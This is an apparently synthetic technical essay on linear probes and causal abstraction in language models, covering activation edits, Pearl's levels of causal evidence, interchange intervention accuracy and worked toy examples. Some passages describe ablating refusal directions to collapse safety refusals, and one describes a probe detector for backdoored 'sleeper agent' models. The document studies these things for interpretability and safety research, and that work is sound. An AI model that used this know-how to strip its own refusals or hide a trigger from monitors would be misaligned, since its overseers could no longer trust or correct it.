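# Linear probes as partial causal abstractions: when a probe direction can be said to cause a model's behaviour

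## Background: probes, edits to activations, and levels of causal claim

A linear probe is a simple statistical model that predicts a property of a neural network's input from the numbers the network computes on its way to an output. The property might be a word's part of speech, the truth of a statement, a person's birth year, or the harmfulness of a request. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put the main period of probing between 2016 and 2019, when researchers catalogued many properties that probes can recover. Probes are still among the most common tools in the field.

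A probe that works also picks out a direction in the space of the network's activations. Good prediction alone cannot support the claim that this direction causes the network's behaviour, for instance that it is the reason a chatbot refuses a request. Researchers test such causal claims by changing the activations along the direction while the network runs and observing the output.

### Activations and the residual stream

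A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then changes these vectors step by step. An activation is the vector that one part of the network computes at one token position for one input. In Llama-2-7B, Meta's 2023 model, the main vector at each position has 4,096 entries, so each of these activations is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

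Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other token positions. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network inside the layer, transforms the vector at each position on its own. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives; each computes an update and adds it on. Barez and colleagues write the result for layer ℓ as

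h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ)),

where h′(ℓ) is the vector after attention has made its addition. Working up from the bottom, h(ℓ) is the token's starting vector plus everything that attention and the MLPs have added so far. This running sum is the residual stream. Later components take their input from it, which makes it the usual place both to read a variable and to interfere with one. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling of the vector before each component takes it in.)

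### What a probe's accuracy measures

To train a probe, a researcher first collects inputs with known labels, say 1,000 requests of which half are harmful. The researcher runs the model on each request and saves the activation from one fixed place, for example the residual stream at layer 12 and the last token. The probe has the form

ŷ = g(W·h + b),

and a fitting procedure picks the weights W and the constant b that make the prediction error on the labelled examples as small as possible. For a numerical target such as a birth year, g does nothing; for a category, it turns scores into probabilities. The language model itself does not change during any of this.

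For a yes-or-no variable, W is a single row of weights. Dividing it by its length gives a unit vector w, the probe direction, and the dot product w·h is the probe's reading of an activation h. Many researchers skip the fitting and use the mean-difference direction, which is the average activation of one class minus that of the other. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed refusal directions this way from 32 prompts of each kind in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*.

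Accuracy is then the share of held-out examples that the probe labels correctly. It measures how well a weighted sum of the activation's entries recovers the label. It doesn't depend on the model's answers, so deleting every layer above the probed one would leave it unchanged.

### Three edits along a direction

The usual causal tests along a single direction w all add a multiple of w to the activation, but differ in how the multiple is set. For example, take an activation h = (3, 1) and a direction w = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The reading is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. In the table, a is a number the researcher chooses, and s is the activation at the same place on a different input, the source.

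| Edit | New activation | New reading | Toy case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | h + a·w | w·h + a | a = 2 gives (4.2, 2.6), reading 4.6 |
| Projection ablation | h − (w·h)w | 0 | (1.44, −1.08), reading 0 |
| Interchange | h + (w·s − w·h)w | w·s | a source reading of −1 gives (0.84, −1.88), reading −1 |

Addition, also called steering, shifts every activation by the same amount, whatever its starting value. The amount has no natural unit. For example, to raise refusal, Joad and colleagues used a strength of 100 in Google's Gemma-2-9B and 2.5 in Meta's Llama-3-8B.

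Projection ablation sets the activation's component along w to zero for every input, so this component can no longer distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one at this point in the model. If refusal drops, the behaviour depended on something along w.

Interchange replaces an activation's component along the probe direction w with the component from another real input. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) illustrates the test with birth years. The model runs on the name of someone born in the 1920s, but its activation is given the w component that the model computes for someone born in the 1980s. If the model uses w for birth year, its answer should move towards the 1980s. The probe needs no special preparation for this edit. *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark of such methods on linguistic tasks, uses the weight vector of a yes-or-no probe directly as the direction.

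None of these edits changes the component of h perpendicular to w. In the toy case, the perpendicular direction is (−0.8, 0.6), and the reading along it is −1.8 before and after every edit. But if another variable's direction is not perpendicular to w, an edit along w also changes that variable.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels according to the evidence they need: association, intervention and counterfactual, or seeing, doing and imagining. Evidence from a lower level cannot settle a question at a higher one. For example, a shop's records of how much people bought at each past price are not enough to determine what will happen if the shop doubles the price tomorrow, because customers may react differently from the way they did when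 earlier prices rose.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the scheme to language models in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Their running example is refusal, the trained tendency of chat models to decline harmful requests, and they ask what a researcher can justifiably claim about the activations behind it.

At the level of association, the researcher only observes. The activation h predicts refusal if the chance of refusal given that activation, p(refuse | h), differs from the overall chance, p(refuse). A probe provides this kind of evidence. It can show that refusal is linearly decodable from a layer, but not that the layer computes refusal or even that the model represents refusal there. The probe could score just as well if an earlier layer encoded something else, such as violent vocabulary, that both shaped the activation at this layer and caused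 the refusal by a separate route.

In an intervention, the experimenter sets a variable's value, which Pearl writes with a "do". Here, the researcher compares p(refuse | do(h := h̃)), the chance of refusal after replacing the activation h with a chosen value h̃, with the ordinary chance of refusal. Editing an activation is an intervention in this sense because, as *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) explains, a neural network is a complete causal graph, in which the components and their connections fully explain how an input becomes an output. Experimenters rarely have a complete causal graph for people or economies.

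A successful edit supports the claim that intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions. Joshi and colleagues add that it does not show that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold on new jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get round the training. The results of Joad and colleagues illustrate the first limit. They computed eleven directions from different kinds of refusal and non-compliance. The directions differed a good deal, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle). Yet adding any one of them produced nearly the same rise in refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. So a successful edit does not show that its direction is the one the model uses. When they ablated a direction taken from safety refusals, those refusals collapsed, but the model still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the time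 on other kinds of prompt, such as incomplete questions and requests for things it cannot do. Joad and colleagues say they use the edits to test whether the directions are relevant, not to prove causal mediation.

An interventional result is nearly always an average over the tested conditions, so the claim it supports depends on those conditions. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, formalizes such a score as an expectation over a distribution of inputs and a distribution of edits, so changing either distribution changes the claim. If one researcher tests mild edits and another tests severe edits on the same model, they are measuring different quantities, even if they use the same name for both.

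A counterfactual question concerns a single case that has already happened. For example, if a model complied with a particular jailbreak prompt, we can ask what change to the activation would have made it refuse. Evidence at this level supports a claim about that one run, and extending the claim to other prompts takes further argument.

This level is very hard to reach in most sciences. In Pearl's example of a drug trial, nobody can rerun the experiment on the same patients without the drug. Researchers can rerun a network under the same conditions because, as Asiaee notes, it has no internal randomness, so a fixed input and a fixed edit always give the same activations and output scores. They can run the jailbreak prompt again with the edit in place and measure the difference.

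A chatbot normally draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so if the edited run makes fresh draws, its text may differ by chance alone. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) separates this chance from the model's computation. It represents sampling as adding a random number to each possible token's score and choosing the token with the highest total. The method infers which random numbers could have produced the original text, then reuses them in the edited model. With these numbers held fixed, the paper found that edits meant to be narrow had side effects, with interventions aimed at gender also altering unrelated completions.

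Joshi and colleagues hold that ordinary activation edits do not amount to counterfactual evidence, because a counterfactual needs a structural model that specifies which factors stay fixed. This seems too strict for questions about vectors and output scores, since the network's own equations are such a model. But people usually care about questions like "Would the model have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful?", and the network's equations contain no terms for recognition or harm. To answer such a question, researchers have to state which activations count as recognising harm and defend that choice.

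The word "counterfactual" causes some confusion because interpretability papers often use it for any edit that gives a component a value it would not otherwise have on that input. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* uses the word this way. In Pearl's scheme, the average effect of such edits over many prompts is still interventional rather than counterfactual evidence.

### Why high accuracy leaves use by the model open

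Barez and colleagues list several ways a probe can succeed by using information that plays no part in the behaviour. The simplest is by detecting a correlate of the property it is meant to detect. Rare and common words differ in their typical parts of speech, so a probe for part of speech can score well by picking up word frequency. A probe for harmful requests might pick up the topic or length of the prompts in its training set.

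The probe may also have found the right variable in a form that the later layers don't use. An activation contains information left over from earlier processing. Each later component multiplies the activation by its own weight matrix. If that matrix sends w to zero, moving the activation along w doesn't change the component's output (leaving aside the small effect of normalisation), however well w predicts the label.

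Emneby and colleagues fitted an ordinary least-squares probe for birth year in Llama-2-7B, with the target scaled to a variance of 1, and its mean squared error was only 0.067. When they replaced one person's component along the probe's direction with another person's (the source), the model's predicted decade was as far from the source person's decade as with no edit, with a mean squared error of 13.7. A second probe, fitted with a penalty on large weights, decoded the year much less accurately, with an error of 0.25, but swapping along its direction cut the decade error to 7.1. Part of the first probe's low error must be overfitting, since Emneby and colleagues scored their probes on the same 8,000 prompts they had used for fitting. Even so, a researcher who chose the probe with the lower decoding error would have picked the direction that had no effect on the decade error.

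An edit can fail because it covers too few token positions. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) studied tasks that a model picks up from worked examples in its prompt. Probes identified the task with 100% accuracy, but edits at a single token position transferred it to another prompt 0% of the time. Edits at nearly all of the positions together did transfer the task. The single-position result therefore rules out control from that one position, but it does not show that the model ignored the information.

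Finally, an expressive probe may compute a property that the network itself does not represent. Suppose a network stores two yes-or-no facts along separate directions and never compares them. A probe with a hidden layer can learn to report perfectly whether the two facts agree. A linear probe cannot compute this from the two stored values, which is one reason to prefer linear probes. But when activations have thousands of dimensions, even a linear probe can memorise many of its training labels.

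In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the classic check for whether a probe can succeed by memorising words. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained probes to predict the tags. A probe could do this only by memorising the words. They defined selectivity as the gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on this control task. For part-of-speech tagging on the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2 on the real task and 71.2 on the control, while an MLP probe scored 97.3 and 92.8. The two probes had almost the same accuracy on the real task, but the MLP could learn arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones.

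Later work criticised control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they remove ambiguity, so a word can't be a noun in one sentence and a verb in the next, and that the best possible solver is a lookup table. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a randomly initialised model, so the control score reflects the activations as well as the probe. Barez and colleagues still recommend reporting such a baseline. This is sensible, but it addresses only the concern about the probe's own capacity. Even a perfectly selective probe can detect a correlate of the property, or information that later layers do not use.

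A probe can be useful for detection even if its direction plays no causal role. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately trained to behave badly when a trigger appears in the prompt. Its direction came from the mean difference between activations on contrasting pairs, such as a question about whether the assistant is doing something dangerous followed by "yes" or by "no". The detector separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random triggered input almost always scored higher than a random ordinary one. The proposed explanation is that the two groups of activations lie so far apart that they stay separate along many different directions. If so, the probe's high accuracy is very weak evidence about which of those directions, if any, the model uses.

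An edit to a model's activations that changes its output is stronger causal evidence than a probe provides. It gives what Joshi and colleagues call a control handle, which they distinguish from evidence that the direction corresponds to a variable in the model's own computation. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical paper on such correspondences, gives the same warning about probes, but it also treats the direction a probe finds as something researchers can test by comparing the network with a simpler causal model under matching interventions. The remaining question is what a researcher must show to justify saying that a direction causes a behaviour.

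## What it means for a probe direction to be a partial causal abstraction

The theory of causal abstraction defines, for an ideal case, when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed causal model of the same system. Researchers have applied it to weather patterns, human brains and neural networks. For a probe, the detailed model is the network itself, and the simple one contains the variable that the probe predicts.

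A single direction in a large language model is unlikely to meet the ideal standard. The literature has no settled definition of a *partial* causal abstraction, but it contains several precise ways to relax the standard, which are enough to build a definition.

### The network, the simple model and the alignment

*Causal Abstraction* defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. An intervention fixes one variable's value and leaves the other variables' rules unchanged. The low-level model is the network, with its activations as the variables and its equations as the rules.

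The researcher writes the high-level model by hand. A simple one for refusal has three variables: the request X, a yes-or-no variable Z for whether the request is harmful, and the output Y. X determines Z, and Y is "refuse" if Z is yes and "comply" if Z is no.

An alignment between the two models assigns a part of the network to each high-level variable and gives a rule for translating that part's values into the variable's. For Z, the part is the reading w·h at one site, and the rule could be a threshold, such as "harmful if the reading is above 2". X and Y are usually easy to align. X is the text of the prompt, and Y is whether the answer is a refusal, which a person or a classifier can judge.

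The reading isn't one of the network's own variables, since every entry of the activation can contribute to it. In the theory, a change of basis makes it a variable. We add n − 1 further unit vectors at right angles to w and to one another, and describe the activation by its readings along all n vectors instead of by its n entries. The readings determine the entries, so no information is lost, and *Causal Abstraction* proves that any such reversible translation gives an equivalent causal model. All three edits along w change the reading along w and leave the other n − 1 unchanged.

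In a small example from the paper, a network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and rotates them by 20 degrees, so that each of its two middle units holds a mixture of both inputs. Rotating the units' values back by 20 degrees gives two coordinates that each hold one input. In these coordinates, the network's output rule is a check on whether the two inputs add up to 2.

Suppose someone asks for a bread recipe, the reading is 0.5, and the researcher sets it to 3. The researcher can work out the high-level outcome in two ways. One is to run the edited network to the end and translate the result, so that the reading of 3 becomes "harmful" and the answer becomes "refuse" or "comply". The other is to translate the edit into "set Z to yes" and apply it to the high-level model, which gives "refuse". If the network still produces the recipe, the two results differ, and the high-level model is wrong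 about this case.

The high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network if the routes agree for every input and for every edit that the alignment covers. In symbols,

τ(L after edit i) = H after intervention ω(i),

where L is the network, H is the high-level model, τ translates states of the network into states of the high-level model, and ω translates edits into interventions.

A probe direction is a partial causal abstraction when it meets two conditions. First, the translated reading must equal the value of Z in the high-level model on every input. Second, whenever the researcher sets the reading to a number r, the network's output must equal the high-level model's output with Z set to the translation of r.

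### Accuracy tests the values, edits test the effects

An exact abstraction needs a perfectly accurate probe, but perfect accuracy is not enough, because accuracy bears only on the first condition. If the reading for any harmful request falls below the threshold, the translation is wrong for that request, and the exact relation fails even if every edit works.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a network small enough to check by hand. The network takes three digits i, j and k and outputs their sum. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then adds the third, so the high-level model is Z = i + j and Y = Z + k. An interchange runs the model on the base input (1, 2, 3) but takes Z from the source input (4, 5, 6), so Z becomes 9 and the output should change from 6 to 12.

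The network has three hidden units, which compute i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output copies the second. For (1, 2, 3), the hidden activation is (3, 6, 3). A probe that reads the first unit recovers i + j exactly on every input. But the output gives that unit a weight of zero, so replacing its 3 with the source's 9 leaves the output at 6.

The same network also shows that a probe's accuracy doesn't indicate whether its direction is inert or has an effect. The second unit minus the third equals i + j on every input, so the direction with weights (0, 1, −1) also gives a perfect probe, apart from a constant scale. Swapping the component along this direction turns (3, 6, 3) into (3, 9, 0), and the output rises to 9. That is half of the predicted change, because the edit splits the change evenly between the second and third units and the output uses only the second. Both probes decode i + j perfectly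 on every possible input, so only the edits can distinguish them, however much data is available.

### One variable among many

A claim about a probe direction can be partial because it covers only some variables, edits or inputs, or because it requires the network to match the high-level model only approximately. Calling the direction a partial causal abstraction means claiming that, for a stated set of edits and inputs, editing the network along that direction has the same effect, to a stated degree, as making the corresponding edit in the high-level model. That model may leave out most of what the network computes.

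Marginalisation, a standard operation in the theory, removes a variable and connects its causes directly to its effects. *Causal Abstraction* illustrates it with a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. One hidden unit holds x₁ − x₂ if this is positive and 0 otherwise, a second does the same for x₂ − x₁, a third holds x₁ + x₂, and the output is half the total of all three. If the third unit is removed from the description, the output rule includes x₁ + x₂ directly, and the description is still correct.

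For a probe, the variables left out include the other n − 1 readings at the same site (4,095 in Llama-2-7B). They still affect the output, so the rule for Y has to account for their influence. In the simple chain from X to Z to Y, the request can affect the output only through Z. This strong claim, known as complete mediation, is probably false for refusal, since many refusals of impossible requests survived the ablation by Joad and colleagues. A more believable high-level model adds an arrow directly from X to Y and uses the rule "refuse if the request is harmful or impossible".

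The second arrow makes the claim weaker and easier to abuse. A researcher can blame any failed edit on that direct arrow unless they write out the rule for Y before testing. With the rule fixed, the causal model still gives definite predictions. For example, setting Z to "no" should turn a refusal into compliance for a harmful request that the language model could carry out, and should change nothing for an impossible one.

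An alignment can leave out values as well as variables. A threshold merges a range of readings into one value, which is legitimate only if the merged readings have the same effect. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, warn against replacing three variables with their sum if different settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes. If a reading of 2.5 leads to a hedged answer and a reading of 6 to a flat refusal, a yes-or-no Z is too coarse. A variable can also be too fine. In a well-known philosophical example, a bird has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that a target's being crimson made the bird peck is misleading, because the bird would have pecked at scarlet too.

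### Some edits and not others

Beckers and Halpern make the set of allowed interventions part of the causal model. They describe an election with 99 voters in three groups and two advertisements that might influence them. The high-level model keeps only each group's total and the winner. If the only allowed interventions are running or not running the advertisements, the high-level model is a good abstraction. But forcing voter 3 to vote yes has no clear counterpart in the high-level model, which contains no individual voters.

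Beckers and Halpern's second example shows how an edit can break an abstraction that otherwise holds. The low-level variables are an object's velocity, height and mass, and the high-level ones are its kinetic and potential energy. Setting all three low-level variables translates into setting both energies. Setting only the mass doesn't, because any pair of energies is still possible with a suitable velocity and height. The translation rule therefore treats this edit as doing nothing at the high level, yet for an object with a given velocity and height it changes both energies. Beckers and Halpern exclude this edit, and the remaining abstraction is useful.

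For a probe direction, the allowed edits are the values the researcher may give the reading. Steering, unlike interchange, can produce readings that no prompt would. *Causal Abstraction* points out that success with steering therefore doesn't imply success with interchange. For example, suppose the reading along some direction is the same for every input. Adding to it may well change the output, but swapping it between inputs never will, because the swap leaves the reading unchanged.

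The theory can still describe a successful steering experiment if the researcher defines the translation ω only on steering edits and claims nothing about swaps. According to *Causal Abstraction*, such an analysis may reveal how to control the network's reasoning but will not uncover how the network reasons. For ablation, the matching high-level model needs only a binary variable for whether the concept has been erased, with no variable for the concept's values. Ablation can test whether the network uses a concept, but not how the network uses it.

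It is legitimate to restrict the edits that a causal abstraction claim covers, but a claim that covers very few has almost no content. Beckers and Halpern take two arbitrary, unrelated causal models and allow each only one background condition and the empty intervention, which changes nothing. Under an earlier definition of abstraction, each model then counts as an exact transformation of the other. They tightened the definition to rule this out, partly by requiring the relation to hold whatever the probabilities of the background conditions. Under any definition, though, a great many high-level models would be consistent with a test of one edit at one strength on twenty prompts.

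### Some inputs and not others

A high-level model may describe the network correctly on some inputs and wrongly on others. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask how to interpret a 70% success rate for interchange interventions. The high-level model could be mostly right or completely misleading about what the network does.

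Researchers trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. Each candidate high-level model had one intermediate variable: one of the three numbers, the sum of two of them, or the total. For every candidate and layer, the researchers learned a 256-dimensional subspace of the activations on which swaps best matched the candidate's predictions. The candidates with one of the three numbers as their variable did well up to layer 4, while only the total did well at layer 11. In the layers between, every candidate except the total was partly right, and the change was gradual.

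Earlier work looked for the largest set of inputs on which an abstraction held perfectly. Pîslar and colleagues consider this too rigid, because one failed swap is enough for total failure. They instead divide the inputs into parts, each with its own high-level model, and assign any left over to a trivial model whose intermediate variable is the final answer. The trivial model is always right but explains nothing. The *strength* of the combined hypothesis is the share of inputs outside the trivial model, and its *faithfulness* is the share of swaps that come out as predicted.

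Researchers can cover more inputs by requiring a lower success rate. In a second task, on Boolean logic with 64 possible inputs, when every swap had to succeed, the single models covered at most about half of the inputs, while one combination of two models covered 75% and another 88%. When the required success rate fell to 80%, the single models covered every input. Coverage and success rate therefore need to be read together, since a paper could describe the same single model as holding on half of the inputs without exception or on all of them with 80% success.

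The method selects inputs by looking at which swaps succeeded, which limits its use on a chatbot. In these tasks this is fairly harmless, because the complete list of inputs has only 64 or 1,000 entries. But nobody can list every request that people might send to a chatbot, and prompts chosen because the edit worked on them are poor evidence about the next prompt. A researcher studying a chatbot needs to describe the set in other terms, such as "one-sentence requests for instructions in English", and then test the edit on new prompts that fit the description.

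A narrow set of inputs can also leave it unclear what Z is. For example, if violent vocabulary occurs in every harmful request and in no harmless one, a perfect score on a swap test, like a perfect score for a probe, supports reading Z as violent vocabulary just as much as reading it as harmfulness.

### How close the match has to be

The exact relation either holds or fails. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) replaces it with a measure of error. The researcher chooses a distance between high-level states to suit the use. In the paper's example, a researcher who doesn't care about one of the variables can give errors in it a weight of zero. For each pair of an input and an allowed edit, the error is the distance between the results of the two routes, and the error of the whole abstraction is the largest of these. An error of zero means the abstraction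 is exact.

The worst case is often too strict a standard, so Beckers and colleagues also define versions that average over inputs or count how often the error exceeds some tolerance. Another version weights low-level edits by their likelihood. They give the example of a heater set to 70°F. A room could in principle average 70°F with one corner superheated and the rest frozen, but real heaters don't produce this, so a model of room temperature needn't account for that case. The same reasoning applies to a probe with a threshold. Readings of 3 and 300 both translate into "harmful", and if no prompt produces 300, a researcher may reasonably give it little weight.

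Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is a simple member of this family. It scores each swap 1 if the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction and 0 if it doesn't, then averages the scores. A direction that fails on one swap in 100 has an IIA of 0.99, but its worst-case error is the maximum possible. *Causal Abstraction* leaves the choice of measure to the application and notes that, for safety reasons, some kinds of input may need a perfectly faithful interpretation.

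An average also depends on the mix of test pairs. Suppose a researcher tests 100 pairs of inputs, and the high-level model predicts that the swap will flip the output for 50 of them and leave it unchanged for the other 50. Suppose too that the network answers every unedited input correctly.

| Direction | Flips right, of 50 | Non-flips right, of 50 | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inert: the swap never changes the output | 0 | 50 | 0.50 |
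| Partly effective | 32 | 48 | 0.80 |
| Disruptive: the swap always reverses the output | 50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The inert direction scores 0.50 without changing any outputs. The second direction scores 0.80, but it produces only 64% of the predicted flips, and most of its score comes from pairs where the output only had to stay the same. With 20 predicted flips and 80 non-flips, the inert direction would also score 0.80. Readers can therefore learn very little from an IIA figure unless the results for flips are reported separately.

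There is a precedent for this in Geiger and colleagues' test of a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The success rates in their full results count only the swaps that should change the output label, so an inert direction gets no credit for leaving the label unchanged. But this measure alone would give the disruptive direction in the table a perfect score, so the results for swaps that should not change the label need reporting as well.

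An unchanged output is weak evidence when the base and the source are both harmful requests, because Z has the same value before and after the swap. Pairs in which Z changes but Y should not are more informative. For example, suppose the base is a harmful request that the model also has no means of carrying out. Replacing its probe reading with that of a harmless request sets Z to "no", but under the rule "refuse if harmful or impossible" the model should still refuse. If it tries to comply instead, the direction probably represents the decision to refuse rather than the judgement that the request is harmful.

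### Whether the definition is too easy to satisfy

So far the alignment has used a straight line through activation space, but the definition of causal abstraction allows the translation to be any reversible function, however complicated. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, an unrestricted translation can map any neural network to any algorithm. Without a restriction, passing the test therefore doesn't distinguish one explanation from another.

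This can happen in a tiny network that receives two bits, a and b, and correctly outputs "same" or "different". At any hidden layer where the four possible inputs give four distinct activations, a researcher who may use any reversible map can label each activation with its input (a, b) and declare that Z is the first bit of the label. To change Z from 0 to 1 on the input (0, 1), the researcher replaces the activation with the one labelled (1, 1). The network then outputs "same", as predicted, and all the other swaps succeed too.

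But the researcher could instead have declared that Z is b, or that Z is the answer to "do a and b differ?", with a as the second label. Every swap at the same layer would still have succeeded. Each edit amounts to running the network on a different input, so the swaps succeed because the network answers correctly and the four activations are distinct, almost regardless of what the layer computes.

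A linear restriction fixes much of this. Suppose the four activations lie at the corners of a square, with a varying along one side and b along the other. One direction then reads a and another reads b, but no single direction with a threshold can read whether a and b differ, because the two inputs where they differ sit at opposite corners. The restriction therefore rejects the third alignment, which is correct because a layer that only stores the two bits has not yet compared them.

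However, linear alignments can also be trivial if they use enough dimensions. In the arithmetic experiment of Pîslar and colleagues, the model with only the total as its intermediate variable had perfect IIA at every layer, including early ones where the evidence suggests that the network had not yet added anything. This is probably because a 256-dimensional subspace can hold all three numbers, so swapping it is much like swapping the whole input, and the output becomes the source's total. A single probe direction can hold far less. Even so, near the end of a network, some direction will more or less determine whether the model refuses or complies, and it will pass most tests for any Z that coincides with the output.

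A drawback of the restriction is that it relies on the linear representation hypothesis, that networks encode variables along directions. If a network encodes a variable along a curve and uses it in that form, swaps along any one direction may fail. A negative result is therefore evidence against the direction tested, but not against the network using the variable.

Researchers disagree about how to respond. *Causal Abstraction* treats a purely linear framework as too restrictive and allows non-linear translations, to be judged by experiment. Sutter and colleagues reply in effect that the experiment provides weaker evidence as the translation becomes more flexible, and that there is no principled way to balance complexity against accuracy. Their objection seems decisive against unrestricted maps, but it is much weaker against a direction that a probe fixed in advance, because the probe was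 fitted using only the labels, not the results of the swaps. A researcher who tries hundreds of directions and sites and keeps the one with the best IIA loses part of this advantage and then needs to test the selected direction on new inputs.

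## Choosing the direction and the place to test

The definition of a partial causal abstraction takes a direction and a site as given, so a researcher has to choose both before testing. The direction and site that give the best probe may not be the right ones to test, though they are the obvious choice, because the direction that reads a variable best may differ from the direction in which activations move when the variable changes, or from the one that affects the output most.

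### A perfect probe for a variable with no effect

Suppose an activation has just two entries,

h = (z + n, n),

where z is the variable of interest, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and n is noise independent of z. Subtracting the second entry from the first cancels the noise. The probe direction w = (1, −1)/√2 therefore has the reading z/√2 on every input, which makes it a perfect probe. The average activation is (1, 0) when z is +1 and (−1, 0) when z is −1, so the mean difference is (2, 0), or (1, 0) as a unit vector. The reading along it is z + n, so it is a worse probe.

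The table gives the activation after each edit. The source input for the interchange has the values z′ and n′.

| Edit | Along the probe direction | Along the mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| Addition of a | (z + n + a/√2, n − a/√2) | (z + n + a, n) |
| Projection ablation | (n + z/2, n + z/2) | (0, n) |
| Interchange | (n + (z + z′)/2, n + (z − z′)/2) | (z′ + n′, n) |

If a network's output is the second entry, the output is n, and z has no effect on it, since flipping z in the input changes only the first entry. But all three edits along the probe direction change the output. Addition lowers it by a/√2. Ablation changes it from n to n + z/2, which makes it depend on z. Interchange lowers it by 1 when z goes from −1 to +1, and raises it by 1 when z goes the other way. A researcher with a perfect probe and three successful edits could easily conclude, wrongly, that z affects the output.

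The trouble is that the probe needs the second entry to cancel the noise, so an edit along the probe's weights also pushes on the second entry. When the interchange takes z from −1 to +1, the new activation is (n, n − 1). This is exactly what the network would compute for z = +1 and noise n − 1, so the edit has changed the noise as well as z. A check for unnatural activations may well miss this. Unedited runs are more useful here, because the average output is the same for both values of z, which could not happen if raising z really lowered the output by 1. (With real prompts this check is weaker, since z is usually correlated with other things that affect the output.)

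Edits along the mean difference give the right answer for this network. They leave the second entry at n, so the output never changes.

If a network outputs the first entry, z + n, changing z from −1 to +1 should raise the output by 2. Interchange along the probe direction raises it by only 1, and ablation along that direction leaves half of z's contribution. Ablation along the mean difference removes all of z's contribution, but also removes n's. Interchange along the mean difference gives z′ + n′, which is right on average but includes the source's noise. Addition along either direction changes the output.

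To change only z, the researcher needs both directions. They measure the current value of z with the probe, then move the activation by (z′ − z) times (1, 0), which gives (z′ + n, n). None of the edits in the table does this, because each uses the same vector to measure the activation and to move it.

### Covariance and gradient

The same split between reading and influence appears in larger networks. To derive the probe direction in general, centre h and z so that both average zero. A least-squares probe picks the w that minimises E[(w·h − z)²]. Setting the derivative to zero gives

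Σw = c, and so w = Σ⁻¹c.

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activation's entries, and c lists each entry's covariance with z. For a yes-or-no variable, c points along the mean difference. In the example, c = (1, 0), and if the noise has variance σ², the rows of Σ are (1 + σ², σ²) and (σ², σ²). Solving for w gives (1, −1) for any σ². The second entry has no covariance with z, but its weight is as large as the first entry's.

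Nothing in this formula depends on what the network later does with h. Influence does. If F(h) is the output, a small step of length ε along a unit vector v changes it by

F(h + εv) − F(h) ≈ ε v·∇F(h),

where the gradient ∇F(h) lists how fast the output changes with each entry. For a step of fixed length, the effect is largest along the gradient, which doesn't depend on the labels. When the output is the second entry, the gradient is (0, 1). A step along the probe direction then changes the output at a rate of −0.71, and a step along the mean difference doesn't change it.

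In *When and How Long?*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) compare the probe direction with the most influential direction in general. They define the most influential direction as the top eigenvector of G = E[∇F ∇Fᵀ], along which the squared slope of the output is largest on average. The probe direction, Σ⁻¹c, can coincide with this eigenvector, but they argue that nothing in the structure of deep networks makes it do so. In their experiment on calendar dates, the probe's subspace was almost orthogonal to an influential subspace.

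The argument is a little too general. G treats every edit as a step of the same length, but ablation and interchange move an activation further when its reading is larger, so their effects also depend on how much the data vary along the direction. There is also a reason for the two to agree at the end of a network trained to predict z, because the last layer is a linear readout of z.

A general-purpose model has usually had no such training, and a probe can then be more accurate than the model's own answers, even at the last layer. *Say What You Know* (Wei, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on yes-or-no questions about pathology images. A linear probe on the last-layer activation was right 91% of the time, while the model's answers were right only 77% of the time. Training on the task's labels gave the probe an advantage, but the model's output still did not make full use of the information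 a linear readout could recover.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, measured how poorly ordinary data can predict the effect of an edit. They worked with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. For a given direction, they regressed the output on the reading and used the slope to predict the effect of an edit. They proved that the gap between this prediction and the gradient's prediction has exactly three parts. The first arises when the output is curved, so the slope fitted across prompts differs from the average local slope. The second arises when the edit moves the activation differently from how activations vary with the reading in the data. The third arises when the size of the edit and the sensitivity of the output vary together across prompts.

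In the two-coordinate network with output n, only the mismatch in movement matters. The regression predicts no effect because the output is uncorrelated with the probe's reading. In the data, activations whose readings differ by 1 differ on average by (1.41, 0), which does not change the output. But an edit that raises the reading by 1 moves the activation by (0.71, −0.71), which lowers the output by 0.71.

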